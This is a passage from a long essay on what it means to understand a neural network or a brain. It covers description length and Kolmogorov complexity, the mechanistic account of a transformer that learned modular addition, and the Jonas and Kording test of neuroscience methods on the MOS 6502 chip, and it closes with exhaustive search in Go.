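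Changing the language changes the description length *K*(*x*) by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as the description of an entire network. Suppose someone adds a command to a programming language that prints all the weights of a particular image recogniser. That network then has a description one symbol long, but nobody understands it any better. The description standard therefore requires a language chosen beforehand, whose terms the reader already understands, much as the question standard requires a list of questions fixed in advance.

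No program can compute *K* for every string. Suppose one existed and was 10,000 bits long. A few extra lines would turn it into a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose *K* is above a million bits. The new program might be 11,000 bits long, but by definition no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, which is a contradiction. Running every short program to see what it prints doesn't work either, because some programs never stop and there is no general method for telling which ones.

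Researchers can still find upper limits, since the length of any program that prints the string is one. Lower limits are much harder to find. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any formal system of mathematics there is a number *L* such that nobody can prove, within the system, that any particular string has a complexity greater than *L*. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that *L* is often no more than a few thousand bits, which is about a paragraph of text.

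This is a problem for a suggestion by Lillicrap and Kording, who wondered whether researchers should look for a proof that networks trained on complex tasks are impossible to understand. With an *L* of that size, a mathematician could at best prove that a given network's weights have no exact description as short as a paragraph, but could never rule out one that fills a page. It might be easier to prove something about a narrower language, or about programs that must finish within a set time.

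### Length against accuracy

People who want to understand a system rarely need an exact description. Suppose a thousand-digit string repeats 01, except that ten of its digits are flipped. The description "write 01 five hundred times" is still correct for 99 per cent of the digits. Adding a list of the ten errors makes the description exact and about 78 bits longer.

Statisticians capture this trade with a two-part code. For a model *H* of some data *x*, they add the length of the model to the number of bits that someone who already has the model still needs to recover the data:

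*L*(*H*) + log₂ (1 / *P*(*x* | *H*))

*P*(*x* | *H*) is the probability that the model gives to the data, so a model that fits well needs few extra bits to encode the data. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model has the smallest total of these bits and the bits that describe the model itself. In the example, that model is roughly "alternate 0 and 1, with an error in one digit out of a hundred", and the extra bits specify where the errors are.

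In 1974 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a "structure function", which measures how well the best model of each length fits given data. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that every curve that meets some obvious constraints is the structure function of some data. Depending on the data, then, the fit may improve abruptly at a certain length and hardly at all afterwards, or it may improve a little with each extra bit, with no natural place to stop.

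Tic-tac-toe, with its three rules, resembles the first kind of data, while Go as Lillicrap and Kording describe it resembles the second. Anyone who wants a short account of Go has to decide how much bad play to accept. Under the description standard, an account must be both short and accurate, so people could reasonably disagree about whether any account of a system like Go qualifies.

### Compressing networks since 2019

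Lillicrap and Kording reported that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Researchers have since found better ways to measure how much information a network holds. Finzi and colleagues explain that the size of the weights file can greatly overstate this amount, particularly for a large network trained on little data.

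One reason a network can have a short description is that many of its weights don't need to be exact. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a two-part code that is shorter for networks whose weights can vary a lot before the error exceeds a set tolerance, because those weights can be specified roughly.

Another approach is to encode the training process instead of the weights. In *prequential coding*, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first training example in a code based on the network's predictions, so that a well-predicted example takes few bits. Both then train their networks on that example, and they repeat the process for each remaining example. The receiver ends up with the data and a copy of the trained network. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode the same data with the trained network,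 is a measure of the information in the network. This was a heuristic argument until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that the difference can serve as an upper bound on a form of description length for the trained weights.

*Requential Coding* (2026) uses training data that a model generates itself to get a code whose length depends on neither the number of weights nor the randomness of the data. It reports far shorter codes than any shown before, and the advantage grows with model size. The method is mainly useful for measuring code length, because the time needed to produce the actual code grows exponentially with a measure of how far two models' predictions differ. The measured length also includes information that the network learned and later forgot, so the true length may be even shorter. The results are for generative models, which learn to produce data such as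 text, so they don't directly replace the old ImageNet figure.

None of this brings people much closer to understanding the networks. Decoding the message recovers the weights but doesn't explain what they do. Lillicrap and Kording had said the same of the compressed networks of 2019, including the small ones that recognize handwritten digits.

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games including Go without using human games, shows a further problem with counting bits. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of the game and the learning procedure are both simple to describe, yet the resulting network is large. In Kolmogorov's sense, the short program that trains the network is a description of its weights. The network's complexity must therefore come from the enormous amount of computation used in training, not from a complicated outside world. Someone who uses the finished network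 doesn't have to repeat that computation. Finzi and colleagues handle such cases by counting only programs that run within a time limit, so a network can be complex for an observer who lacks the computing time to repeat the training.

### Why a short statement of behaviour is not enough

Stating briefly what a system does is often easy. "Take the opponent's king" states the goal of chess, but Marr thought it hardly adequate as a description of the problem a chess player has to solve. Similarly, the statement that an image network "labels photographs as a person would" is mostly true, but it is short only because it refers to how people label photographs without explaining it, and nobody has a short account of how they do that.

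Even a precise description of a system's behaviour leaves out the algorithm. Someone who knows only that a device adds cannot predict what would happen if a part broke, or explain why the device is slow on some sums.

### Understanding the recipe instead

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that if nobody can describe a trained network briefly, people should try to understand how it came about. This means understanding its architecture (how the units connect), its objective (what training rewards) and its learning rule (how the weights change after each example). Researchers who publish a new network already describe these parts in a few equations and point to the data, which no reader could take in as a whole.

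Lillicrap and Kording likewise recommend that neuroscientists ask how the brain *learns* to work. Many neuroscientists hope to describe brain activity compactly, as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each nerve cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They allow that brains may be easier to understand than artificial networks in some respects, for instance if brains turn out to be strongly modular.

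Lillicrap and Kording expect the brain's recipe to be compact because it has to fit into the genome, which holds at most 6 billion bits. That is 750 megabytes, which is still a long description, so the argument depends on only a small part of the genome mattering for the brain. They point out that much of the genome is redundant and that it contains only about 20,000 genes, but they concede that nobody knows how much information the non-coding parts contribute.

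People who know the recipe can build another network of the same kind. They can also answer some useful questions about why a network has a certain property by changing one ingredient. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) reviews how vision scientists do this. For example, image networks tend to rely too much on texture and too little on shape. When researchers trained a network on images that kept the shapes but varied the textures, this bias decreased, so the training images are at least partly responsible for it.

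People who understand a network's code still can't say what algorithm the network has learned, which of its parts they could remove, or, without running it, how it will treat an unusual photograph. Ierusalem and Senin (2019) argue on these grounds, in *What does it mean to understand?*, that understanding a network's code doesn't amount to understanding the network, just as knowing physics doesn't amount to understanding the brain.

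Ierusalem and Senin also deny that compactness explains why people understand code. People would understand 10,000 lines of code better than a model with 1,000 weights, even though the code is longer, because a programmer can trace how a mistake in one line affects everything else. They instead require a description to cover the system at every level of abstraction, leave no unexplained gaps between the levels, and agree with new facts as they come in. They use compactness only to choose between descriptions that meet these requirements equally well.

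The objection to the recipe seems right to me, but the example of the long program is less damaging. Lillicrap and Kording claim only that compactness is necessary. Programmers cope with 10,000 lines because they can sum up each part in a sentence and forget the details, so they have a short description even if the file is long. The three requirements are also very strict, since hardly anyone could describe an ordinary computer at *every* level without gaps.

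### The network that learned to add on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small trained network that seemed to have the kind of short description Lillicrap and Kording had found lacking. The network was trained to do addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with a single layer and more than 220,000 weights. Its training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums.

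A neural network trained on a set of sums at first only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right as well. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. They had known about it since 2022 and had the complete code for training networks that do it, but they did not know what such a network had learned.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the following algorithm from the weights:

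1. Turn each number into an angle, as on a clock face with 113 hours. The network stores the sine and cosine of the angle *wa* for the number *a*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k* is the frequency, and determines how many times one goes round the circle while counting from 0 to 113.
2. Add the two angles with the rules of trigonometry, such as cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*. Going past a full turn does the subtraction of 113 automatically.
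3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. Do this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

The network needs several frequencies because one circle barely separates neighbouring answers. With *k* = 1, the correct answer to 100 + 50, 37, scores 1 and the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

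Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output raised the error sharply, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent, so the part their account left out had been making the network slightly worse. A formula built from the five waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the network with simple formulas, and the error rose by only 3 per cent.

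Knowing the algorithm also helped the researchers explain the training. They could measure how much of the circular method was present at each stage, and found that it grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on unseen sums stayed poor. Performance on those sums improved suddenly only later, as the network shed what it had memorised. This supports Ierusalem and Senin's view, because people who had only the recipe could not have known what to measure.

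### Revising the short description

Other researchers have extended the result. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalised the algorithm to other mathematical operations, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a similar use of trigonometry in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the circular arrangement recurs reliably across many such studies.

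The middle of the algorithm is more controversial. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that some use a method they called the Pizza, instead of the one Nanda and colleagues described, which they called the Clock. In the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints for 1 + 3 and for 12 + 4 both lie in the direction of 2. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the slice the midpoint falls in. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre, and the network makes up for this by using several circles.

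In a network whose attention mechanism (the part that controls how inputs combine) was held constant, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for 75 per cent. Small changes in how a network was set up seemed to determine which method it learned, even though the training sums were the same. If so, knowing the data and the task exactly isn't enough to predict which algorithm a network will learn.

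Later work disputes that there are two methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that all these networks share one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders after several divisions. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks by looking at groups of units instead of single ones. The supposed Clock networks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had trained, formed the same flat disc as the Pizza networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

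The original description still holds for the circles at the start and the waves at the end. But it seems to have been wrong about how the network combines the two numbers, even though it fitted the network's scores very well. A short account can therefore predict outputs accurately and still get the algorithm wrong. It is also unclear how much detail an account of the algorithm should include. At a coarse level, the Clock and the Pizza both add angles on a circle, so one could call them the same algorithm.

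The modular-addition networks show that training can produce a system a person can describe in four steps, even though nobody chose the weights. But all 12,769 sums follow from one rule, so a network that learns them has learned very little about the world, and these networks don't refute the argument about balloons. Nanda and colleagues stress that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks. Researchers now use methods such as sparse circuits and parameter decomposition to look for short descriptions of parts of language models.

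## What did the test on a microprocessor show?

Nobody knows what a complete understanding of a brain would look like, so it is hard to tell whether a method of studying brains is leading towards one. Lazebnik (2002) described a similar difficulty with cells in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*. He studied how cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject, but it seemed to him that they understood the process less as facts accumulated. His school mathematics teacher had recommended testing an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he asked how biologists would try to repair a transistor radio.

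In his story, the biologists buy a large supply of identical radios, sort the hundred or so parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. The music stops when they remove a certain wire, which leads to a long metal rod, so they name the rod the Most Important Component. Then a graduate student finds a graphite object that some radios need instead of the rod. An engineer would guess that both parts are aerials, but the biologists split into two camps and argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which part the radio needs.

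Lazebnik asks whether the biologists can fix the radio once they have catalogued every part and connection. They can if a part has burnt out and looks different from the same part in a working radio. They probably can't if several parts are out of tune, because a badly tuned part looks normal and has the right connections. Any trained repairman could fix a radio with this problem.

Later writers took from this essay the standard that understanding a system means being able to repair it. This resembles the question standard with a single question, what to change to make the radio play again. But Lazebnik thought the biologists lacked a language, and that concern is closer to the description standard. Engineers draw circuits by fixed rules and with quantities attached, so they can recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen before. Repair is an imperfect test of either standard,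 since a person with enough spare parts could keep swapping them until the radio worked.

### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out an experiment similar to the one Lazebnik had imagined. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A group of engineers called the Visual6502 team had dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out the complete wiring diagram, with 3,510 transistors. Each transistor is a switch that an electrical signal turns on or off. A simulation built from the diagram tracks every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and is accurate enough to run the original games.

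Jonas and Kording treated the console as an animal and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and left out the joystick hardware.

Jonas points out in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that people designed this chip from the transistors up, so they already have a sense of what it means to understand it. Jonas and Kording judged their results against the account that engineering students learn. In that account, the processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off, carries it out and moves on to the next. Small stores called registers hold the numbers it is working on, and an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, and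 each gate consists of a few transistors. A one-bit adder takes two binary digits and gives their sum and a carry, so 1 and 1 give 0 with 1 to carry.

This is a demanding form of the description standard, because it requires a short account at each level and the links between the levels. Jonas and Kording asked whether an analysis brought them any closer to that account, and did not expect it to produce the whole thing.

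### Seven methods and their results

They began with the wiring. An algorithm that sorts nerve cells into types by their connections had earlier sorted the transistors around three of the chip's registers. One group contained the transistors that store information from one clock tick to the next, and two others mostly contained inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another group controlled how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. These groups are real, but physically the chip has only one type of transistor, and nobody could work out from the groups that the chip fetches and executes instructions.

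Jonas and Kording next tried lesions, the oldest way to find out what a part of the brain does. They damaged each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, and checked whether the console still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published figures add up to 3,511, so one of them must be too high by one.) Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" for a neuroscientist to name a transistor after *Donkey Kong* because only that game needs it. They point out that the transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, and a game fails if it needs one that no longer works. A transistor in the first row may also matter more than it seems, because a game counted as working if it drew one correct frame, even if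 it would have crashed soon afterwards.

Neuroscientists also measure *tuning*, which is how a cell's firing rate varies with some feature of the world, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike" and compared the spike rates with the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some of their curves resembled those in papers about the visual cortex. But Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they displayed had no direct role in setting the brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

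The researchers then looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly to predict how often many of them would switch together. Biologists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across groups in nerve cells, and have often hoped to learn from it how the cells interact. But very simple interactions can also produce this combination, as they do in the chip.

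Electrodes in the brain often pick up the combined activity of many cells near the tip, called the *local field potential*. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching over small areas of the chip. The signals had rhythms that differed between areas, and they grew weaker at higher frequencies in much the same way as signals in the brain. Some neuroscientists take that pattern as strong evidence that the brain organises itself into a critical state, on the border between order and disorder. The 6502 is unlikely to do this. Its rhythms are by-products of the computation, and an engineer could ignore them.

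*Granger causality* is a test for whether one signal influences another. Signal X "Granger-causes" signal Y if the past of X improves a forecast of Y that already uses the past of Y. The test can mislead because it measures only prediction. A falling barometer, for example, helps to forecast a storm but does not cause it. Jonas and Kording applied the test to five areas of the chip. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects the results of arithmetic, and that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. But it also indicated that two independent parts of the decoder communicate during *Donkey Kong*, and it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall*. The chip had an advantage over a brain here, because Jonas and Kording could record from parts whose functions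 they knew.

The last method, *non-negative matrix factorisation*, used all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximates a large table of activity as the sum of a few patterns with no negative values, a little like separating a recording of a band into its instruments. Jonas and Kording looked for six patterns. Two closely followed the chip's clock signals, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

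This is the best result, because the method found real and important signals without any information about the design. But Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number was the easiest to interpret, and they could name the patterns only by comparing them with 25 known signals. Someone without that list would have seen a regular beat without knowing whether it controlled the computation or was a by-product of it.

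### Judging the lesions by both standards

Jonas and Kording concluded that their results fell well short of a satisfying understanding. They were clearly right by the hierarchical account, and therefore by the description standard. The same data can also be read as meeting the question standard fairly well, though they did not apply that standard.

Suppose the list has 10,530 questions, one for each pair of transistor and game: does the game still start if that transistor alone is stuck on? The lesion experiment answers all of them, and anyone who has the results can look up the answers. The transistors that stop a game are close to what Ramaswamy calls 1-vital sets. No neuroscientist has a comparably complete list for a mammal.

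But the list leaves out the roughly 6.2 million pairs of transistors, and two transistors that each seem unnecessary may be able to replace each other. It also covers no other games, and Jonas and Kording doubt that the results would carry over to other games.

The lesion results fail the description standard because they are thousands of entries long, and even a reader who memorised them all would not learn that the chip adds, or how. Summarising them as "about 44 per cent of the transistors are essential to every game" makes them short but leaves out the algorithm. The other methods did slightly better, since a correct arrow from the registers to the accumulator belongs in any description of the chip. However, only someone who already has the description can tell the correct arrows from the wrong ones.

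### Were the behaviours too coarse?

A processor can run almost any program, and the rules of *Donkey Kong* are in the game's program rather than in the chip. SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) therefore objects that the lesion study mixed up two levels. It compares the study to damaging someone's brain and then testing only whether they can play *Donkey Kong*. Many injuries would make that impossible and many others would make no difference, so the results might look much like those from the chip. It argues that testing the basic operations a processor is for, such as adding two numbers, comparing them or fetching one from memory, would have been better.

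Jonas and Kording accept much of this. They write that the lesions could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, and that this shows how important it is to isolate behaviours. They defend the test by saying that neuroscientists have the same problem, because even a simple laboratory task involves attention, several senses and much else.

The defence is only partly convincing. As Jonas and Kording themselves say, clever experimenters often try to find a task that engages just one kind of computation. Neuroscientists can't do this perfectly, but there was little chance to try it in the test on the chip. The test is therefore better evidence about analysing data than about neuroscience as a whole, which also involves choosing what data to collect.

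### Were the methods used naively?

Jonas and Kording describe their use of the methods as naive, and the methods as "classic" ones that graduate students learn. They acknowledge that newer techniques might reveal more. Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure to understand a chip does not mean that a whole field will fail to understand the brain, given decades to develop specialised tools and theories. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They end their paper by saying that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current approaches.

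In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests an approach that might have worked. An experimenter would set the voltages on a single transistor and observe the output, then do the same for a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates. They could then control the inputs and observe the outputs of small circuits such as adders, and finally use the wiring diagram to put the pieces together.

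This seems plausible for the chip, where a small group of transistors often has one definite job. Jonas and Kording also thought that someone with a strong understanding of binary numbers might find an adder by controlling the inputs and outputs of one region. An experimenter who had never heard of binary would see eight wires go on and off and have no reason to look for a carry. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which returns to the study nine years later, likewise concludes that what was missing was a theory of which structures do which job, not more data. If so, people may need part of the description before their experiments can supply the rest.

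Benster concedes that the approach is much harder to apply to a brain. Biologists have a fairly good account of single nerve cells, but nobody knows what the next level up consists of, or whether a hierarchy can summarize the brain.

### Is a brain too different from a chip?

Jonas and Kording reason, as Lazebnik had, that an approach that works poorly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complex one. This assumes that a chip is a simpler system of the same kind as a brain. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute rejected that assumption in Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment*. He regards brains and microprocessors as completely different types of computer, so he isn't surprised that they need different methods. Engineers can reverse-engineer a chip with a logic analyser, which records digital signals. The instrument would be useless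 on a brain, but that wouldn't show that it doesn't work on chips.

SelfAwarePatterns points out that damage to a particular brain region very often causes the loss of a particular ability, which is not what happened with the 6502. The author suggests that brains are so slow compared with chips that much of what they do has to be built into the hardware. Lesions would then reveal more about a brain than about a general-purpose processor.

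Jonas and Kording grant that one should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but they point out that most of the differences should have made the chip easier to analyse. It has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can reach every part of it. They also doubt that functions are as neatly localised in the brain as people assume, since even the primary visual cortex contains very different cells side by side. Lesions in real brains can be puzzling too. Benster describes an experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of cells in larval zebrafish, and the fish swam more often after losing part of an area thought to be important for swimming.

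Sejnowski's objection counts against the broadest conclusion, that these methods cannot lead to an understanding of the brain. It is much less effective against a narrower one, that a neuroscientist who finds strong tuning, rhythms or weak correlations in a brain needs some further reason to think they matter there. However different brains and chips may be, the chip shows that all three can appear in a system where they reveal almost nothing about the computation.

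### Testing the same tools on artificial networks

One way to answer Sejnowski is to test the tools on something more like a brain. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes using trained networks. Their units work in parallel, roughly as neurons do, and some networks trained to recognise objects predict the activity of cells in the visual cortex. As with the chip, experimenters can observe and alter everything in these networks.

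One large difference from the microprocessor is that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, which Lindsay counts as an advantage. People who already know the answer may believe that a method led them to it when they partly relied on their own knowledge. The 25 known signals of the 6502 illustrate this risk. People may also develop methods that find only the kind of simple mechanism they expected.

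Without a known answer, researchers need another way to tell whether a tool has succeeded. Lindsay's solution is to act on what the tool suggests and see whether the prediction comes true. She grades the outcome in four steps:

1. The analysis gives no result, or one that nobody can interpret.
2. It gives some intuition about the network, but nothing precise enough to act on.
3. It gives a definite idea that researchers can test in a new experiment.
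4. They do the experiment, and it confirms the idea.

Her example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy images. An analysis that separated the network's activity into patterns that reflect the digit and patterns that reflect the noise would reach the third step. If removing the noise patterns then made the network recognise digits better, the analysis would reach the fourth. Lindsay also wants researchers to decide beforehand which tools and networks they will test, and to publish their failures.

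She describes the goal as a compressed account of the steps a network takes to transform information, which is very close to the description standard. But her test checks whether a prediction is right, not whether the account is short or complete. A tool could reach the fourth step by correctly identifying the noise patterns, even if the rest of the algorithm remained unknown.

Some tools had already done badly on artificial networks. Lindsay reviews several studies which found that single-unit tuning matters far less to a network's performance than its prominence in neuroscience would suggest, and that networks with strongly selective units can even perform worse. This supports the result from the chip in a system that is harder to dismiss as unlike a brain. Another study examined a popular method that compares two systems by which inputs they treat as similar. The results depended partly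 on features of the networks unrelated to their function, whereas some measures of how activity changed over time were more consistent. Artificial networks can't replace the chip for every test, though. Most of them have no natural rhythms or local field potentials, so they are poorly suited to testing whether those are informative.

### The 6502 as a test bench

Jonas and Kording also hoped that other researchers would use the chip to check new methods, and some have. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists the chip's simulator among the systems for testing methods that infer causes from observations.

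Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, used the microprocessor to improve on Granger causality. They first needed to know which transistors affect which others. The wiring diagram shows which transistors are connected but not which one affects the other, so they disturbed each transistor that behaved differently from the rest and recorded what changed within the next half clock cycle. In one short stretch of *Donkey Kong*, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs of transistors were cause and effect.

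They then trained a neural network to recognise such pairs from undisturbed recordings alone, using transistors from one half of the chip, and tested it on transistors from the other half, at different times in the game. It did significantly better than Granger causality and other standard methods. The same approach also worked better on simulated brain scans and on data about genes.

Jonas and Kording had found that Granger causality did not reliably show whether one transistor affects another, so this method is real progress if understanding a system means being able to answer questions about it. It helps less if understanding means describing briefly what the system computes and how, because even a longer and more accurate list of causes isn't such a description. The method also has to learn from many known causes in the same kind of system, and neuroscientists know very few for most brains.

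## Can a system meet one standard and fail the other?

Someone who has the lesion results for the 6502 can answer thousands of questions about the chip without knowing its algorithm. Those questions left out a great deal, but Ramaswamy's six questions show that someone could answer a better list and still not know the algorithm. Conversely, people know exactly what some systems compute, and by what steps, but still cannot answer simple questions about them.

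### The answer sheet

Ramaswamy chose questions with short answers. For instance, he didn't ask for a list of all the degenerate circuits. The answers for any one circuit therefore fit together on a short sheet.

In a circuit of *n* neurons, an answer that names a set of neurons takes *n* bits, with a 1 for each neuron in the set and a 0 for each of the others. A row of zeros can stand for "there is none", because the empty set is never a correct answer. Questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 have a separate answer for each size *k* from 1 to *n*, while questions 3 and 4 have one answer each. Question 5 asks for a number, but there are fewer than 2ⁿ sets of any one size, so *n* bits are enough for that too. The sheet therefore holds 4*n* + 2 answers of *n* bits each:

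(4*n* + 2) × *n* = 4*n*² + 2*n* bits

For the worm's 302 neurons, the sheet contains 1,210 answers and takes up 365,420 bits, or about 46 kilobytes. Its length grows only as the square of *n*, so it is well within Ramaswamy's limit, and looking up an answer takes almost no time. By his formal definition, anyone who has the sheet has a comprehensive understanding of the circuit.

But they may not even know when the behaviour occurs. Consider two circuits, each with four neurons *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The behaviour occurs when both neurons in at least one of these pairs are active:

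- **Circuit 1:** *a* and *b*, *b* and *c*, or *c* and *d*.
- **Circuit 2:** *a* and *b*, *b* and *d*, or *c* and *d*.

The same 72-bit sheet is correct for both circuits. In each, {*a*, *b*} is a minimum degenerate circuit, no single neuron is vital, and there are three minimal 2-vital sets, one of which is {*b*, *c*}. But silencing *a* and *d* stops the behaviour in circuit 2 and not in circuit 1. A person with only the sheet cannot predict which will happen and knows nothing about the steps in between.

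None of this undermines Ramaswamy's theorem, which matters as long as people who cannot answer such questions do not fully understand the circuit. The sheet is a counterexample only to the converse, also part of his definition, that people who can answer them do understand it.

### Can a stricter examination exclude the sheet?

An obvious objection is that the holder of the sheet has the answers but could not have obtained them alone. Ramaswamy's theorem is about how much work it takes to obtain the answers, and the sheet hides this work because somebody else has already done it.

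This complaint is hard to build into the standard. For one particular circuit, a program that prints the sheet is a very fast method of obtaining the answers. It seems reasonable to require a method that also works for other circuits, since the sheet for one worm may be wrong for the next. But if P and NP differ, no fast method works for every circuit, so nobody would pass, not even an engineer who had designed the circuit in question. We would have to settle for a method that works on a family of similar circuits, which somebody would have to choose.

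Another reply is to add questions to the list until no sheet can hold the answers. Levesque describes a case where this works in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He was answering the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man producing perfect replies in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Levesque replaces Chinese with addition. A person who cannot add sits in a room, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and must use a book to find each list's sum.

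Book A, a table of all the answers, would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, but by Levesque's figure the universe has only about 10¹⁰⁰ atoms. A partial table would not help much, because even one with 10²⁰ entries would almost never include a list chosen at random. Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for applying it column by column, with carrying. Levesque argues that a person who memorises Book B has really learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

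His argument is convincing for addition, which has a short rule, but other systems may not have one. Suppose we add to Ramaswamy's list every question of the form "does the behaviour still occur if the experimenter silences this set of neurons?" The worm has 2³⁰² such sets, so no sheet could cover them, but a person with an exact simulator can answer each question with a single run. With the simulator and the old sheet, they can pass the enlarged examination without having a short account of the algorithm. To pass with a larger list, people need something much smaller than a table, but it may still be far too large for anyone to grasp.

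*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) discusses a similar table for conversation, which would hold a suitable reply to every possible exchange up to some fixed length. Some of Searle's critics accepted that such a table would understand nothing, but argued that a compact, efficient program with the same replies would have to contain representations of concepts and be able to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but takes no position on it. Even if the critics are right, a person could have a copy of the program without knowing how it worked.

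We could also leave the list open and let an examiner ask anything. The holder of the sheet would soon fail, but so would everyone else, because we know of no fast way to answer some questions about large circuits. A researcher could also never claim to have finished, and the main advantage of fixing the list in advance was that it made clear when the work was done.

A better compromise is to fix a very large pool of questions in advance and draw a few at random on the day. Ordinary examinations deal with memorised answers this way, and it excludes the sheet, but not the simulator when the questions are about single runs. The test can also be too easy, because some systems give the same output for nearly every input, and a person who always names that output will almost always be right.

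### Exhaustive search in Go

A few lines are enough to define perfect play at Go. To find the value of a position, list the legal moves, find the value of each resulting position in the same way, and take the one that is best for the player whose turn it is. When the game is over, count the points. (The rules must also prevent games from going round in circles for ever.)

The last paragraph gives a short, complete and accurate account of what a machine playing by this method would compute and by what algorithm. Anyone who has read it meets the description standard as well as anybody could, but they have no practical way to tell which player is ahead after ten moves on a full-sized board, or where the machine would play first.

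The method quickly becomes impractical as the board grows. In *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (2009), Van der Werf and Winands used a search program with many shortcuts, such as skipping moves that could not affect the result. The program examined about 2,600 positions in two thousandths of a second on a 3×3 board. On a 5×5 board, it examined 603 million positions in 14 minutes and found that Black can win the whole board by starting in the centre. A 4×7 board, which has 28 points compared with 361 on a full-sized board, took more than ten days and 363 billion positions.

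Computers have become faster since then. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) reports solving the five-by-five board again, under a rule that no earlier board position may recur, after Black opens in the centre. Solving each of White's possible replies, other than a pass, took 53 to 89 seconds on 192 parallel threads. But even the paper's larger boards, such as five by six and three by ten, are tiny. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) concerns Killall-Go, a simplified game in which White wins by making a single group of stones safe. Many experts believe White wins on a seven-by-seven board, but researchers were still trying to prove it.

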